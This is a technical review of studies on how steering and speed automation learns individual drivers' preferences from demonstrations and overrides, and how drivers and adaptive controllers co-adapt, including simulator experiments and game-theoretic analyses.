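If the driver moves 1.5 metres, a must be three times b. The weights could be 3 and 1, or 30 and 10, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which action is best. Engineers usually resolve this by fixing one weight at 1.

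A more serious ambiguity arises when two features always change together. The driver may also dislike entering the oncoming lane, which adds a term c·d². The best distance is then 2a / (a + b + c), so one observation can't separate b from c. The three drivers below all move 1.5 metres on a two-way street but behave differently on a one-way street, which has no oncoming lane.

| a (room) | b (staying in the centre) | c (oncoming lane) | Two-way street | One-way street |
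|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 m | 1.8 m |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 m | 2.0 m |

A single van on the one-way street would help the automation tell these drivers apart, but another hundred on the two-way street would not. The variety of situations can therefore matter more than the number of examples. Similarly, the automation can't learn which side a driver prefers from an obstacle with only one open side, because every driver has to pass there.

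The formula also assumes that the driver wants exactly 2 metres of room. A driver who wants 1.5 metres and doesn't mind leaving the centre would steer the same way. The method finds weights only for the features and targets that the designer has written down.

A real driver's movements also vary from one van to the next. Inga, Köpf and colleagues, in *Individual Human Behavior Identification Using an Inverse Reinforcement Learning Method*, allow for this by giving each movement a probability proportional to e^(−J), so that low-cost movements are more likely. They then look for the weights that make the recorded movements most probable. In the example without the oncoming lane, this gives a bell curve centred on 1.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 35 centimetres for weights of 3 and 1, and 18 centimetres for weights of 12 and 4. The ratio of the weights now sets the driver's average,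 and larger weights at the same ratio mean less variation.

In their experiment, five people turned a steering wheel to keep a marker on a moving line on a monitor for 90 seconds. The cost function penalised distance from the line, wheel speed and torque. With the weight on torque fixed at 1, the weight on distance ranged from 22.9 to 28.8 for three people and was 14.2 and 14.7 for the other two. The first three followed the line more accurately, so the weights may partly reflect skill rather than preference. Automation that copied the other two people's weights would also copy their inaccuracy.

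### Do weights from manual driving still hold when the automation is on?

It is easiest to learn about a driver while they steer alone. In *Evaluating Human Behavior in Manual and Shared Control via Inverse Optimization*, Inga, Eitel and colleagues tested whether the weights learned this way also describe the same person steering with automation. Participants did a tracking task with a similar wheel and monitor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, rather than driving.

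The 42 participants (average age 23) followed the line for four minutes alone and four minutes with gentle assistance, in random order. The assistance behaved the same way for everyone and was too weak to follow the line perfectly by itself. The researchers fitted weights to the same stretch of about 15 seconds near the end of each run, when participants had got used to the task.

The weight on distance from the line, relative to torque, changed between the two conditions. The statistical test ranked participants by the size of their change and added up the ranks of those who went against the trend. The sum was 3, and any sum below 195 would have been significant at the 0.1% level. At most two of the 42 participants could have gone against the trend, and their changes were among the smallest. The direction of the change was therefore very consistent, but the test does not measure how large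 the change was.

For the one participant whose recordings the paper plots, the manual weights predicted the wheel angle well in both conditions, but not the torque the participant applied when the assistance was on. Torque is the most important quantity for a haptic automation to predict, because it is where disagreement between the driver and the automation shows up.

The weights might change because people care less about accuracy when they have help, but there is another possible explanation. Suppose holding the wheel exactly on target takes 1 Nm, and the driver's cost is q times the squared error plus the square of the driver's torque, with the error measured as a fraction of the target angle. A driver with q = 9 applies 0.9 Nm alone, so the wheel reaches 90% of the target angle. If the automation adds 0.5 Nm, the model predicts that the driver will apply 0.45 Nm and the wheel will reach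 95%.

But the driver may simply be used to steering to 90%, and so apply 0.4 Nm. Fitting the model to that torque gives q = 4, less than half the original weight, although the driver is following the same path. Such behavior would fit Mai and colleagues' finding that drivers adjusted their own steering to keep the combined steering the same. The Karlsruhe model also assumes that people know in advance what torque the automation will apply, which makes such errors in the fitted weight more likely.

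A designer can use manual driving for a first estimate of the driver's path, but should fit the driver's torque with the automation switched on. If the automation changes its impedance, it may need to refit the torque or continuously estimate the driver's steering gains. The experiment tested only one level of assistance, and the driver and automation followed the same visible line, so it can't show how the weights change when the two steer toward different sides of an obstacle.

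### The first drive and the first half hour

On the first drive, the automation can start from what drivers usually do, then adjust to the individual as it gathers evidence. *Inverse Learning for Data-driven Calibration of Model-based Statistical Path Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this. It follows the Bayesian idea of starting with a prior, a belief held before seeing new data, and updating it.

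Their planner tries to stay near the centreline, keep a chosen speed, limit acceleration and keep its distance from other cars. The method learns how much deviation from each aim a driver tolerates, along with settings such as the minimum distance to another car. For these settings, the update is a weighted average:

setting = p·(driver's own value) + (1 − p)·(common value), where p = t² / (t² + 25)

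Here t is the driving time in minutes. The common minimum distance is 8 metres. The third column shows how this distance changes for an imaginary driver whose own data indicate 14 metres. The last column shows how fast the planner took a bend after learning from one real participant, who had professional test-driving training.

| Driving time | Weight on the driver's own data | Minimum distance (example) | Speed in the bend |
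|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 0% | 8.0 m | 36 km/h |
| 5 min | 50% | 11.0 m | 41 km/h |
| 10 min | 80% | 12.8 m | 48 km/h |
| 30 min | 97% | 13.8 m | 49 km/h |

A standard Bayesian update that treats every minute as equally informative would give the driver's own data a weight of p = t/(t + 5). This weight also reaches 50% at five minutes, but it is 17% after one minute, compared with 4% here. The lower early weight keeps one unusual minute from having much effect.

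The formula uses only elapsed time. Five minutes on an empty road count as much as five minutes of overtaking, although they provide no information about how much distance the driver keeps from other cars. For a steering automation, it would make more sense to count relevant encounters separately for each preference. It could then assign high confidence to its estimate of how a driver takes bends while still having almost no information about which side of a van they prefer to pass on.

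Five people drove a simulated oval track for 15 minutes without traffic and 15 minutes with seven slow cars. Their settings differed widely, with a minimum distance of 13.6 metres for the most cautious driver and 5.9 metres for the test driver. The planners also reproduced much of each driver's speed in the bends. But the researchers had calculated the common values from these same five people, so none of them was new to the system. A stricter test would adapt to each driver from common values calculated without that driver's data. The researchers also didn't test whether people liked riding with the finished planners.

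Learned settings also need limits. Menner and colleagues tested the planners on circles of different sizes. All of them slowed down in tighter turns, but the test driver's planner slowed only slightly. It drove a circle with a radius of 25 metres at 48.2 km/h, a sideways acceleration of 7.2 metres per second squared (nearly three-quarters of gravity), which many cars could not sustain on a wet road.

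Steering automation that doesn't yet know a driver can also adjust its impedance so that the driver can easily override a wrong guess. It might plan to pass on the side most people choose, much as Shih and colleagues' task module would, but resist the driver's steering only lightly unless the driver's course leads to a collision.

### Learning when the driver steps in

Drivers who are dissatisfied with the automation often correct it, and their corrections show where they disagreed and what they did instead. Drivers also make these corrections while the automation is on, which avoids the problem found in the Karlsruhe experiment.

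Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested this idea for speed in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They started with a production system that automatically slows the car for bends and speed limits. The driver can raise or lower the set speed by an offset, but the system discards the offset at the next change of speed limit and does not keep it for the next drive. The researchers, several of whom work for Porsche, built a version that stores the driver's corrections for each place on the route.

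When the driver uses a pedal, this version first shifts the correction slightly earlier, because people react late. It then sets the new target speed halfway between its old target and the driver's speed, because people tend to overreact. If it planned 80 km/h and the driver always wants 100, it plans 90 on the next drive, then 95, then 97.5. When the driver changes the set speed instead, it adopts the change in full.

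Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove a 4.5-kilometre rural road in a moving simulator. They drove with the production version three times, twice with corrections and once without, then did the same with the learning version.

| | Production version | Learning version |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
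| Time with a pedal correction | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Time with a set-speed correction | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| Time with either | 54.7% | 23.0% |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but everyone drove the learning version second, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Participants also knew that the systems adjusted to them in some way. Set-speed corrections fell the most, partly because the researchers did not count an offset as a correction once the learning version had remembered it. Remembering offsets does spare the driver work, but a system that only stored the last set speed for each stretch of road would do the same.

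*Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (Xu, Adouane and colleagues, 2026) examines overtaking on a French motorway. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car in front, often accelerates too gently for drivers pulling out to overtake, so they press the accelerator. The system resumes when they let go.

The study had one driver, an experienced commuter in a Renault, who made three round trips. The driver was not allowed to override the system on the first trip, drove entirely manually on the second, and could override freely on the third. Of 223 overtakes, the researchers used 140 for learning, 88 manual and 52 overrides. They sorted these into three groups, with strong, moderate and almost no acceleration. A program then predicted each overtake's group from 11 measurements taken beforehand, and a neural network refined the predicted curve.

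The program chose the right group 89% of the time, which matches 25 correct out of 28 test cases. For overrides, the predicted acceleration was off by 0.031 metres per second squared on average, about a fifth of the strong group's average peak of 0.15. The unit may be wrong, because a car accelerating at that peak rate would gain only about 5 km/h in ten seconds, which is very slow for a vigorous overtake. The neural network reduced the average error by only 5% compared with using the group's average curve, so a designer could probably leave it out. The system has not yet controlled a car, so nobody knows whether it would reduce this driver's overrides.

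Lane changes are closer to the steering problem. *Accelerating the Evolution of Personalized Automated Lane Change through Lesson Learning* (Hu, Lei and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that updates the automation after every takeover. The method learns which positions relative to nearby cars tend to lead to a takeover, and avoids them when planning the next path. It also adjusts the planner's weights so that the path runs closer to the middle of the remaining zone.

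Drivers stopped taking over after 13.8 takeovers on average, with a range of 6 to 26. Starting with experience from earlier situations made learning 24% faster, and each update took 0.08 seconds. However, all of the drivers were simulated, with fixed preferences, and took over only when the car departed from those preferences. A real driver might switch the system off permanently after five takeovers, before it had finished learning.

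Some of these preferences were also extreme. The "aggressive" driver expected a lane change to take 1.7 seconds. If that covers the full 3.5 metres to the next lane, the sideways acceleration must reach at least 4.8 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration due to gravity. The method's "perceived safe zone" is only the zone where the driver is unlikely to take over, so the automation needs a separate collision check.

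### What no correction means

The methods differ in how they treat a driver who doesn't step in. Hu and colleagues count a position as acceptable whenever the automation drives through it without a takeover. Schwager and colleagues leave the speed unchanged where the driver doesn't step in. Xu and colleagues exclude overtakes in which the driver accepted the cruise control's acceleration, because they treat only active driving as evidence of what the driver wants.

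Leaving these cases out can make a driver look more aggressive than they are. In the overtaking study, 49 of the 52 overrides involved strong or moderate acceleration, compared with 27 of the 88 manual overtakes. Traffic may have differed between the trips, but overrides would involve more acceleration anyway, because a driver has no reason to press the accelerator when the car is already fast enough. Automation that learned only from overrides would predict that this driver nearly always wants to accelerate.

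How easily a driver can step in also affects the data. In the system that Schwager and colleagues modified, pressing the accelerator suspends the automation only until the driver lets go, but pressing the brake switches it off until the driver turns it back on. Drivers therefore have more reason to tolerate a speed that is slightly too high than one that is slightly too low, which could raise the learned speed over many drives.

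### What an override means

A driver who pulls the wheel to the left may always prefer to pass on the left, may have seen a child on the right, or may be avoiding something the sensors missed. The torque can look the same in all three cases, but the automation should learn something different from each.

| Reason for the override | What would point to it | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting preference | The driver does the same at similar obstacles on different days | A change in the preference weights |
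| Momentary need | The override happens once, or only in particular circumstances | Nothing, or a preference limited to those circumstances |
| Mistake by the automation | The sensors later find an obstacle on the planned path | A detection error, not a preference |
| Accident | The driver reverses it almost at once | Nothing |

In all but the last case, the automation should normally yield first and work out the reason afterwards.

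The learning version in the simulator study did not do this sorting. It stored every correction, including accidental ones, which the affected participants found hard and irritating to get rid of. The halving rule, which protects against overreaction, helps to explain why, because each correction removes only half of the remaining error. If a driver accidentally adds 20 km/h, the system keeps 10 for the next drive. Correcting that leaves 5, and correcting it again leaves 2.5.

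Schwager and colleagues propose classifying each correction by its likely reason, then learning only from corrections that recur in the same place over several drives. Suppose, for illustration, that one driver in five has a lasting preference at a particular spot, and that these drivers correct the steering there 80% of the time, while other drivers do so 10% of the time. After one correction, the probability that the driver has a lasting preference rises from 20% to 67%. A correction on the next pass raises it to 94%, while a pass without one lowers it to 31%. Waiting for a second correction would therefore filter out many corrections that were accidental or met a momentary need.

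Obstacles are rarely in the same spot twice, so it may be better to group overrides near them by circumstances than by place, as the overtaking study suggests. The driver in that study overrode the automation more often when travelling slowly, close behind another car and well below the desired speed. These overrides could look like passing moods if the automation recorded only their frequency, but recording the situation as well shows a fairly regular pattern.

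Neither study with real drivers involved a conflict over steering. A pedal press has a clear beginning and end, but a driver under haptic shared control applies some torque almost all the time, so a designer would first have to decide how much opposing torque, and for how long, counts as an override.

### A personal path or a choice of styles

A car can let the driver choose from a few settings instead of learning continuously. Cars on sale in 2026 commonly offer several following distances and driving modes such as comfort or sport. These settings work from the first minute, and the driver knows what has changed and can undo it. But the driver can choose only from options the manufacturer thought of, and the chosen setting applies everywhere, although drivers may want a different speed in only a few bends.

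A personal model adds more when people differ more within each style. The five people who followed the line in the first Karlsruhe experiment fell into two groups. The average error between model and recording was 0.154 with each person's own weights. It would be 0.153 using one well-chosen person's weights for each group, and 0.163 using a single set for all five. The error combines angle, speed and torque, so these values are meaningful only relative to each other. In this simple task, two sets of weights would have worked as well as five personal ones.

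In *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control*, Ghys (2020) made a similar comparison with haptic steering in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Eighty-five people first drove a winding road without help. About eight weeks later, 32 of them returned to drive it with automation. Half had the most common driving style, and the other half cut the curves.

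Each driver tried four paths for the automation: the centreline, the average path of each of the two groups, and their own average path from the first session. They drove each path with weaker and with stronger steering guidance. The group averages resemble profiles that a driver could pick from a menu, except that these drivers didn't choose them.

The personal path generally led to the least conflict, which Ghys defined as driver and automation applying noticeable torque in opposite directions. Drivers who adjusted their steering to the automation also had little conflict with their own group's average path. Even with a personal path, drivers with the common style were in conflict 48% of the time as they approached left-hand curves under the stronger guidance, although the torques were small.

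Drivers' satisfaction ratings were not clearly higher for the personal path. On a scale from −2 to 2, drivers with the common style gave it 0.95 with the stronger guidance and gave the centreline 0.88, although none of the 85 people had naturally driven along the centreline. The same group gave the curve-cutting path −0.42. The curve cutters themselves gave their own group's path only 0.56, lower than the centreline. These drivers seem to have cared more about avoiding a path that felt too aggressive than about getting exactly their own.

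One reason may be that a driver's "own path" varies from curve to curve. The median driver used their most common style in only 67% of the curves. People may also want the automation to drive differently from them. Schwager and colleagues cite two studies in which people preferred automation that resembled their own driving, and two in which they preferred a more defensive style.

A sensible design could combine the two approaches. The driver chooses a style before the first drive, which gives the automation a better starting point than the average of all drivers. The automation then learns small, local changes from repeated corrections, within limits that keep the path clear and the speed legal. The driver should be able to see and reset what it has learned. In the simulator study, participants complained most often that the learning version gave no explanation for its behavior. Several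 preferred its speed but still rated the production version higher overall, mainly for this reason.

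## How drivers change when the automation adapts

Anything the automation learns about its driver can go out of date. Researchers call a partner "non-stationary" if its behavior changes over time, but they use the word for three different things.

| | Example | Does one driver change over time? | Does the design cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between drivers | The owner passes vans on the right, and a friend who borrows the car passes them on the left | No | No |
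| Drift | A driver gains skill over a year, tires over an evening or comes to trust the automation | Yes | No |
| Reaction | A driver steers less because the automation has begun to steer more | Yes | Yes |

Trust is a borderline case because it depends partly on what the automation has done. Changes in trust count as drift here when they continue while the automation behaves as before.

If a different person is driving, the automation needs to identify them, but if the same driver's behaviour has gradually changed, the automation needs newer data. Newer data don't solve the problem when the driver is reacting to the automation, because its next adjustment will change the driver's behaviour again.

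*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of these effects, though for wrist movements rather than steering. Twenty people followed a moving target while wearing a motorised wrist exoskeleton that carried a one-kilogram load. The controller continuously estimated how much importance each person gave to accuracy and adjusted its torque to suit.

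Over five two-minute assisted trials, differences between people accounted for 74% of the variance in that weight, and variation within each person accounted for the other 26%. The within-person share combines drift, reaction and measurement noise. Each person's torque became more closely correlated with the motor's torque, although tracking was no more accurate in the last trial than in the first. People were apparently still learning to work with the controller after their accuracy had levelled off.

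The researchers then varied how much effort the controller was set to save the person. With more assistance, the same people applied less torque and tracked the target about as well. Across the low and medium settings, people who gave accuracy more weight than others did at one setting tended to do so at the next. This ordering disappeared at the highest setting, so a program that observed people only under strong assistance would have learned little about how they differ. The study didn't measure fatigue or trust.

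### Drivers fill in around the automation

The two-point model of steering describes a driver who watches a near point on the road to stay in lane and a far point to prepare for bends. Mai, Julius and Mishra (2024), in *Analysis of human steering behavior differences*, found that a version of this model predicted their one participant's steering well when the participant controlled the vehicle, but not when an autonomous controller did. The participant made 20 runs of 30 seconds each.

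The five drivers in their later study adjusted their own part so that the combined steering still followed the model, which suggests why. Mai and colleagues also had to add a constant bias to the model, because drivers did not aim for the exact centre of the lane. They may have misjudged distances or preferred to be off-centre. Automation that steers for the exact centre could therefore meet a small, steady opposing torque even from a driver who is content.

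A program that recorded only the driver's steering input could misclassify the driver's adjustment to the automation as a change in what the driver wants. This is one reason a cost function fitted to manual steering can fail once the automation is on.

An engineer can keep the automation's behaviour fixed for a while to separate a driver's reactions to its adjustments from drift in the person's driving. If the driving keeps changing during that time, the change is not a response to a new adjustment.

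### An automation that estimates the driver's effort

The automation can also adjust its part to fit the driver's. Flipse (2021) tested two ways of doing this in *Guiding Co-Adaptation in Physically interacting Human-Robot Teams*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology that appears to have no later journal or conference version.

Eighteen people aged 24 to 89, most of them in their twenties, turned a motorised steering wheel to keep a grey cross on a moving yellow circle. Everyone did four 77.5-second trials alone and four with each adaptive rule, in varied order. The screen showed no road, and it showed the target only at its current position.

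The automation estimated each person's steering gain, meaning how much torque the person applies for a given error. It did this without a torque sensor, by repeating these steps:

1. It measures the wheel angle, calculates the wheel's speed and acceleration, and compares the wheel's movement with the target's.
2. It guesses the person's torque by multiplying the current error by its estimate of the person's gain.
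3. It adds the motor's torque and uses a model of the wheel's inertia, damping and stiffness to predict how the error will change.
4. If the wheel moves differently, it attributes the difference to the person and corrects the estimated gain.

If the person responds only to the angle error e, the correction simplifies to

rate of change of L̂ = K·e²·(L − L̂) / (1 + κ·e²)

Here L is the person's true gain and L̂ is the estimate. The program doesn't have the value of L, but the difference between L and L̂ affects how the wheel moves. K sets the speed of learning, and κ limits the influence of large errors. Because the error is squared, the estimator learns very little when the wheel is close to the target. With K and κ both set to 1, an error of 0.1 gives a learning rate about fifty times lower than an error of 1.

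Flipse first tried the estimator on a program that applied known torques to the wheel. The estimates were usually roughly correct within 15 seconds. A person then steered weakly, strongly or against the target, as instructed. The estimated response to the angle error followed these changes, but the estimated response to how fast the error changed did not, so Flipse concluded that the person was ignoring that speed.

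From the gain, the automation works out a preference weight for accuracy, Q̂H, then sets its own weight, QA, by one of two rules:

filling in: QA = C₀ − Q̂H

matching: QA = C₁ + Q̂H

Under the filling-in rule, the automation's weight on accuracy and the person's always add up to C₀, so the automation's weight rises when the person's falls. Under the matching rule, the automation's weight starts from a minimum of C₁ and rises with the person's. Flipse calls these rules negative and positive reinforcement, respectively. Under both rules, the automation then applies the torque it would apply in a Nash equilibrium between two agents with those weights.

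| | Alone | Matching | Filling in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median tracking error | 7.45° | 6.47° | 5.55° |
| Median estimated control share | not applicable | −0.281 | −1.03 |
| Person's part of the total gain, from that share | all | 36% | −1.5% |
| Person's part by their own rating | not applicable | 59% | 40% |

The control share is the person's gain minus the automation's, divided by their sum. It is 1 when the person does everything, 0 when both contribute equally and −1 when the automation does everything. Below −1, the person's estimated gain is negative, so the person seems to be steering away from the target while the automation steers towards it. Flipse classes this as competition.

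The median of −1.03 is weak evidence of competition, since it puts the person's gain at about −1.5% of the automation's. The model of the wheel accounted for only 72% of the variation in its angle, and the estimator attributes whatever the model misses to the person. Hands resting on the wheel also add drag. It is safer to conclude that in a typical trial under the filling-in rule, the estimator detected almost no useful steering from the person. The participants thought they were contributing more than that, but Flipse didn't ask whether they felt they were competing.

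All the differences between conditions were statistically significant, but the tests for tracking error and estimated share treated the 72 trials in each condition as independent when they came from 18 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A bigger problem is that nobody steered with constant assistance, so the experiment can't separate the effect of automation that adapts from that of automation that helps a lot.

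### Why the best tracking came with the least effort

A simplified wheel shows why people under the filling-in rule could do less and track better. Suppose the wheel turns at a speed equal to the sum of the two torques, and each agent's cost is its weight times the squared error, plus its own squared torque. At the Nash equilibrium, the person's gain pH and the automation's gain pA satisfy

pH² + 2·pH·pA = QH and pA² + 2·pH·pA = QA

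Adding the two equations and applying the filling-in rule gives

(pH + pA)² + 2·pH·pA = C₀

The sum of the gains determines how firmly the pair corrects an error. For C₀ = 1, it changes like this as the person eases off from an equal share:

| Person's gain | Automation's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.10 | 1.21 | 1.11 |

The total gain is lower when both contribute because each agent leaves part of the correction to the other at the equilibrium. A person who stops steering therefore gets better tracking, and one who pushes slightly the wrong way gets the best tracking. Flipse's data showed the same pattern under this rule, with higher total gains and smaller errors when people's estimated weights were lower.

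The estimator can then fail to detect that the driver has started steering properly again, because it learns from error and a high total gain keeps the error small. Flipse acknowledges this as a design flaw.

The matching rule has the opposite effect, because good tracking requires the person to keep working. With C₁ = 0, the automation's gain in the simplified version equals the person's, so a person who lowers their gain from 0.41 to 0.10 cuts the total gain from 0.82 to 0.20.

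In rehabilitation robotics, slacking is people's tendency to put in less effort when a machine helps them. Flipse saw some participants put in less and less effort from trial to trial under the filling-in rule, usually without realizing it, and considers the slacking hypothesis confirmed. That conclusion is too strong because the study had no constant-assistance condition for comparison.

Drivers may also steer less for reasons other than laziness. Suppose the driver, like those in Mai and colleagues' study, aims for a fixed combined amount of steering, say 1.0, while the automation aims for 1.1. Each starts by contributing 0.5. The automation raises its part to 0.6 to reach its target, so the driver drops to 0.4 to bring the total back to 1.0. The automation then goes to 0.7 and the driver to 0.3. After five rounds the driver contributes nothing, although the driver's target never changed.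 If the driver had the higher target, the automation's contribution would fall to zero instead.

This fits what participants told Flipse. Those who tracked well got little assistance under the filling-in rule and tended to like that rule, while those who tracked less well found it too dominant and preferred matching.

Drivers can put in less effort because the automation is already steering where they want to go. Huijsing, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, varied how much of the steering for upcoming bends the automation supplied in a driving simulator. Stronger support cut drivers' steering effort by 81% and the conflict between the driver's and the automation's torques by 70%. The cars also strayed less from their line, and drivers preferred the stronger support. Reduced effort becomes a problem if the driver has also stopped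 watching the road.

Flipse recommends the matching rule as a way to improve tracking and keep people engaged, but warns that it may be unsafe when the operator lacks skill. For a car, the warning should probably outweigh the recommendation. A driver who looks down at a phone steers less, and an automation that matched this would reduce its help just when the driver needed it. An automation that filled in for the driver would keep the car on its path but let the driver's inattention go unnoticed. A designer could set a minimum level of assistance and check attention separately, for example with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes.

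The four trials under each rule lasted just over five minutes in total, and the estimator could take the first 15 seconds of each to settle. With more trials, a decline seen over four might continue, level off or reverse as people worked out what the automation was doing. Flipse suspects that people change their strategy much more slowly than the estimator adapts, and suggests provoking a change by altering the task or the automation partway through.

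### Drivers may use the help to go faster

People doing a tracking task can benefit from assistance only by tracking better or working less, but drivers can also use it to go faster. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, let 24 people choose their own speed in a simulator. They drove a car 1.8 metres wide along a winding lane 2.2 metres wide, marked by cones, with instructions to drive as they normally would while hitting as few cones as possible.

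Everyone drove without guidance and with each of three kinds of haptic guidance. The first was continuous. The second was the same up to 125 km/h, then faded to nothing at 130 km/h. The third stayed off until the car was heading for a position at least 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane.

| Average | No guidance | Continuous | Fades at high speed | Only when off-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
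| Speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
| Time above 125 km/h | 9.8% | 23.8% | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| Time outside the lane | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |

With continuous guidance, drivers went 7.6 km/h faster than without it, which gives a car about 15% more energy in a crash. They still left the lane less than half as often, so the guidance helped them steer, but the higher speed offset some of the safety benefit. Their average torque on the wheel hardly changed (0.75 Nm without guidance and 0.76 Nm with it), so an engineer could not have detected the change in behaviour from torque alone.

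The guidance that faded at high speed kept nearly all of the benefits without the extra speed. The evidence that guidance acting only off-centre also avoids the extra speed is weaker, because drivers' average speed with it did not differ significantly from their speed with either manual driving or continuous guidance.

An earlier simulator study by Mars and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between groups with and without haptic guidance. Melman and colleagues think that study may have been too insensitive, because it compared different people and speeds vary a lot from person to person. Their own task was also unusual, because steering limits speed on a narrow lane lined with cones, so help with steering makes a higher speed possible. On an ordinary motorway, the speed limit or the traffic may matter more.

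Drivers changed in response to continuous guidance even though it didn't adapt to them, so a designer should expect drivers to react even to fixed automation. The fading version worked by changing the consequences of speeding, because drivers who went above 125 km/h began to lose the guidance.

### What different adaptation rules do to people

How an automation responds to its driver can determine the behavior the pair settles into, even if the driver's goals stay the same. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) demonstrated this with a simple game on a computer screen in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*. They ran three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online.

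Each person moved a cursor sideways to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number, m, which a program controlled and the person couldn't see. The program had its own quantity to minimize, ½m² + h² − hm, so its best reply to any h was m = h. The two goals were neither the same nor directly opposed.

In the first experiment, the program moved m towards its best reply at one of seven speeds. In the slowest version, m stayed fixed at −0.2. The person's best position for a fixed m is h = m/3 − 2/15, which is −0.2 when m = −0.2. The Nash equilibrium is therefore h = m = −0.2, and people's positions centred on this value.

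In the fastest version, m copied h almost instantly. The person's cost then became 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2, and people moved there instead. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the human, since the person in effect commits first. Participants could reach it by noticing where the bar was shortest, without knowing that they had a follower.

Whether the program adapts slowly or fast depends on how quickly a person explores. If the program updated 60 times a second, the rate at which the researchers recorded data, the slowest version that adapted at all took about six seconds to get most of the way to its best reply. Even with that version, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium.

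In the other two experiments, the program changed its response rule (how m depends on h) between trials. In the second experiment, it shifted m by a constant in every other trial and measured how far the person moved in return. It then picked the best rule for a person who reacts that way, and repeated the whole process ten times. The theory predicts a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each side correctly predicts how the other will react and responds as well as it can. The slopes of the response rules moved towards this equilibrium by a statistically significant amount, but the shift in people's positions was not statistically significant.

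In the third experiment, the program tried two slightly different slopes, compared its own cost under each and moved toward the slope with the lower cost. After ten rounds, people's positions had moved to zero, the program's ideal outcome. The theory predicts that the program will reach m = (5/11)·h. Under that rule, the program's response makes the bar taller whenever a person moves the cursor away from zero in either direction, so the person's best choice is to stay at zero. The program's final slopes differed from the predicted value, but its final costs were not distinguishable from the lowest possible.

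The table gives the costs at each predicted outcome, calculated from the researchers' formulas.

| What the program does | Predicted outcome | Person's cost | Program's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed or adapts slowly | Nash equilibrium | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Adapts its action fast | Stackelberg equilibrium led by the person | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Learns how the person reacts | Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | 0.060 | 0.043 |
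| Tunes its response rule to lower its own cost | The program's ideal outcome | 0.096 | 0 |

The person does worst against a program that doesn't adapt. The program never had to infer what the person wanted. In the last row, it reached the outcome that favoured it by observing only its own cost, while the person responded sensibly at every step. In the same way, an automation that tuned its resistance to minimise overrides could teach its driver to stop overriding without ever steering where the driver wanted to go.

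Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, repeated the first experiment in versions where people controlled the cursor in two dimensions. Slow adaptation again led towards the Nash equilibrium, and fast adaptation towards the equilibrium in which the person leads. But outcomes shifted back towards Nash when a grid of shaded dots around the cursor showed the cost of nearby positions. This is probably because the grid showed what each position would cost if the program stayed where it was, so people who followed the lighter dots had less reason to discover that the program would respond to them. A dashboard display that showed a driver the best move given the automation's current plan could have the same drawback.

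The convention map assumes a Nash equilibrium, so it may be wrong for an automation that responds quickly. In the one-step steering game, an opposed automation that replies instantly makes the driver commit first. This reverses the earlier case, in which the automation committed first, so the car ends at −0.2, slightly on the automation's side of the obstacle. A driver can therefore commit first and still not get the path they want. Fast adaptation helps the driver get that path only if the automation changes its target as well as its torque.

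These games differ greatly from driving. The bar gave people a goal and constantly showed them how well they were doing, whereas drivers have to judge this for themselves. Participants felt no force from the program. Each game also had a single smooth low point for the person to find, so the results offer little evidence about how a pair would choose between two sides of an obstacle.

### Minutes, weeks and months

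The 13.9-kilometre course in Melman and colleagues' study takes under eight minutes to drive at the speeds people chose. Someone who commutes for half an hour each way spends about forty times as long with their automation in a week. The experiments above therefore measure how people first react, and a driver's behaviour after several months could be quite different.

Melman and colleagues explained each type of guidance and let people practise with it before the measured runs, because research on other driver assistance suggests that some changes appear only once drivers have learned what a system does. A first drive could therefore understate the increase in speed. It could also overstate the loss of effort, if drivers relax at first and become more active after the automation's first few mistakes. If drivers used the automation for a long time without a mistake, they would probably put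 in less effort.

Switching the automation off can reveal whether the driver's own steering has changed. In *Should drivers be operating within an automation-free bandwidth?*, Melman and colleagues tested 32 drivers in a simulator with different levels of haptic support. They found that when the guidance failed just before a curve, drivers' steering swung dangerously from side to side. Guidance that acted only when the car left a band around the centre of the lane reduced this over-reliance. The drivers had evidently got used to the guidance within one session, and an automation that yields suddenly after months of firm steering could expose the same over-reliance. Designers should therefore limit how fast the assistance can fall, even when the driver seems to want less of it.

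## Methods for a partner whose strategy keeps changing

Steering automation can cope with a changing driver in three ways. It can track the driver by giving old data less weight, predict how the driver will react to the automation, or act so that the driver settles into one way of steering.

A driver might respond to every clash by going, at the next obstacle, to the side the automation has just chosen. If this driver went right at the last obstacle and the automation went left, the driver will go left next. Automation that copies the driver's last choice will go right, and the two will keep swapping sides at every later obstacle. Automation that has learned how this driver reacts predicts the switch and goes left too. Automation designed to get the driver to settle on one side also stays left, because the driver then has no reason to move again.

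| | Tracking | Predicting | Settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits a driver who | Changes for reasons of their own, such as tiredness or growing skill | Reacts to the automation in a regular way | Keeps switching between solutions that are equally good |
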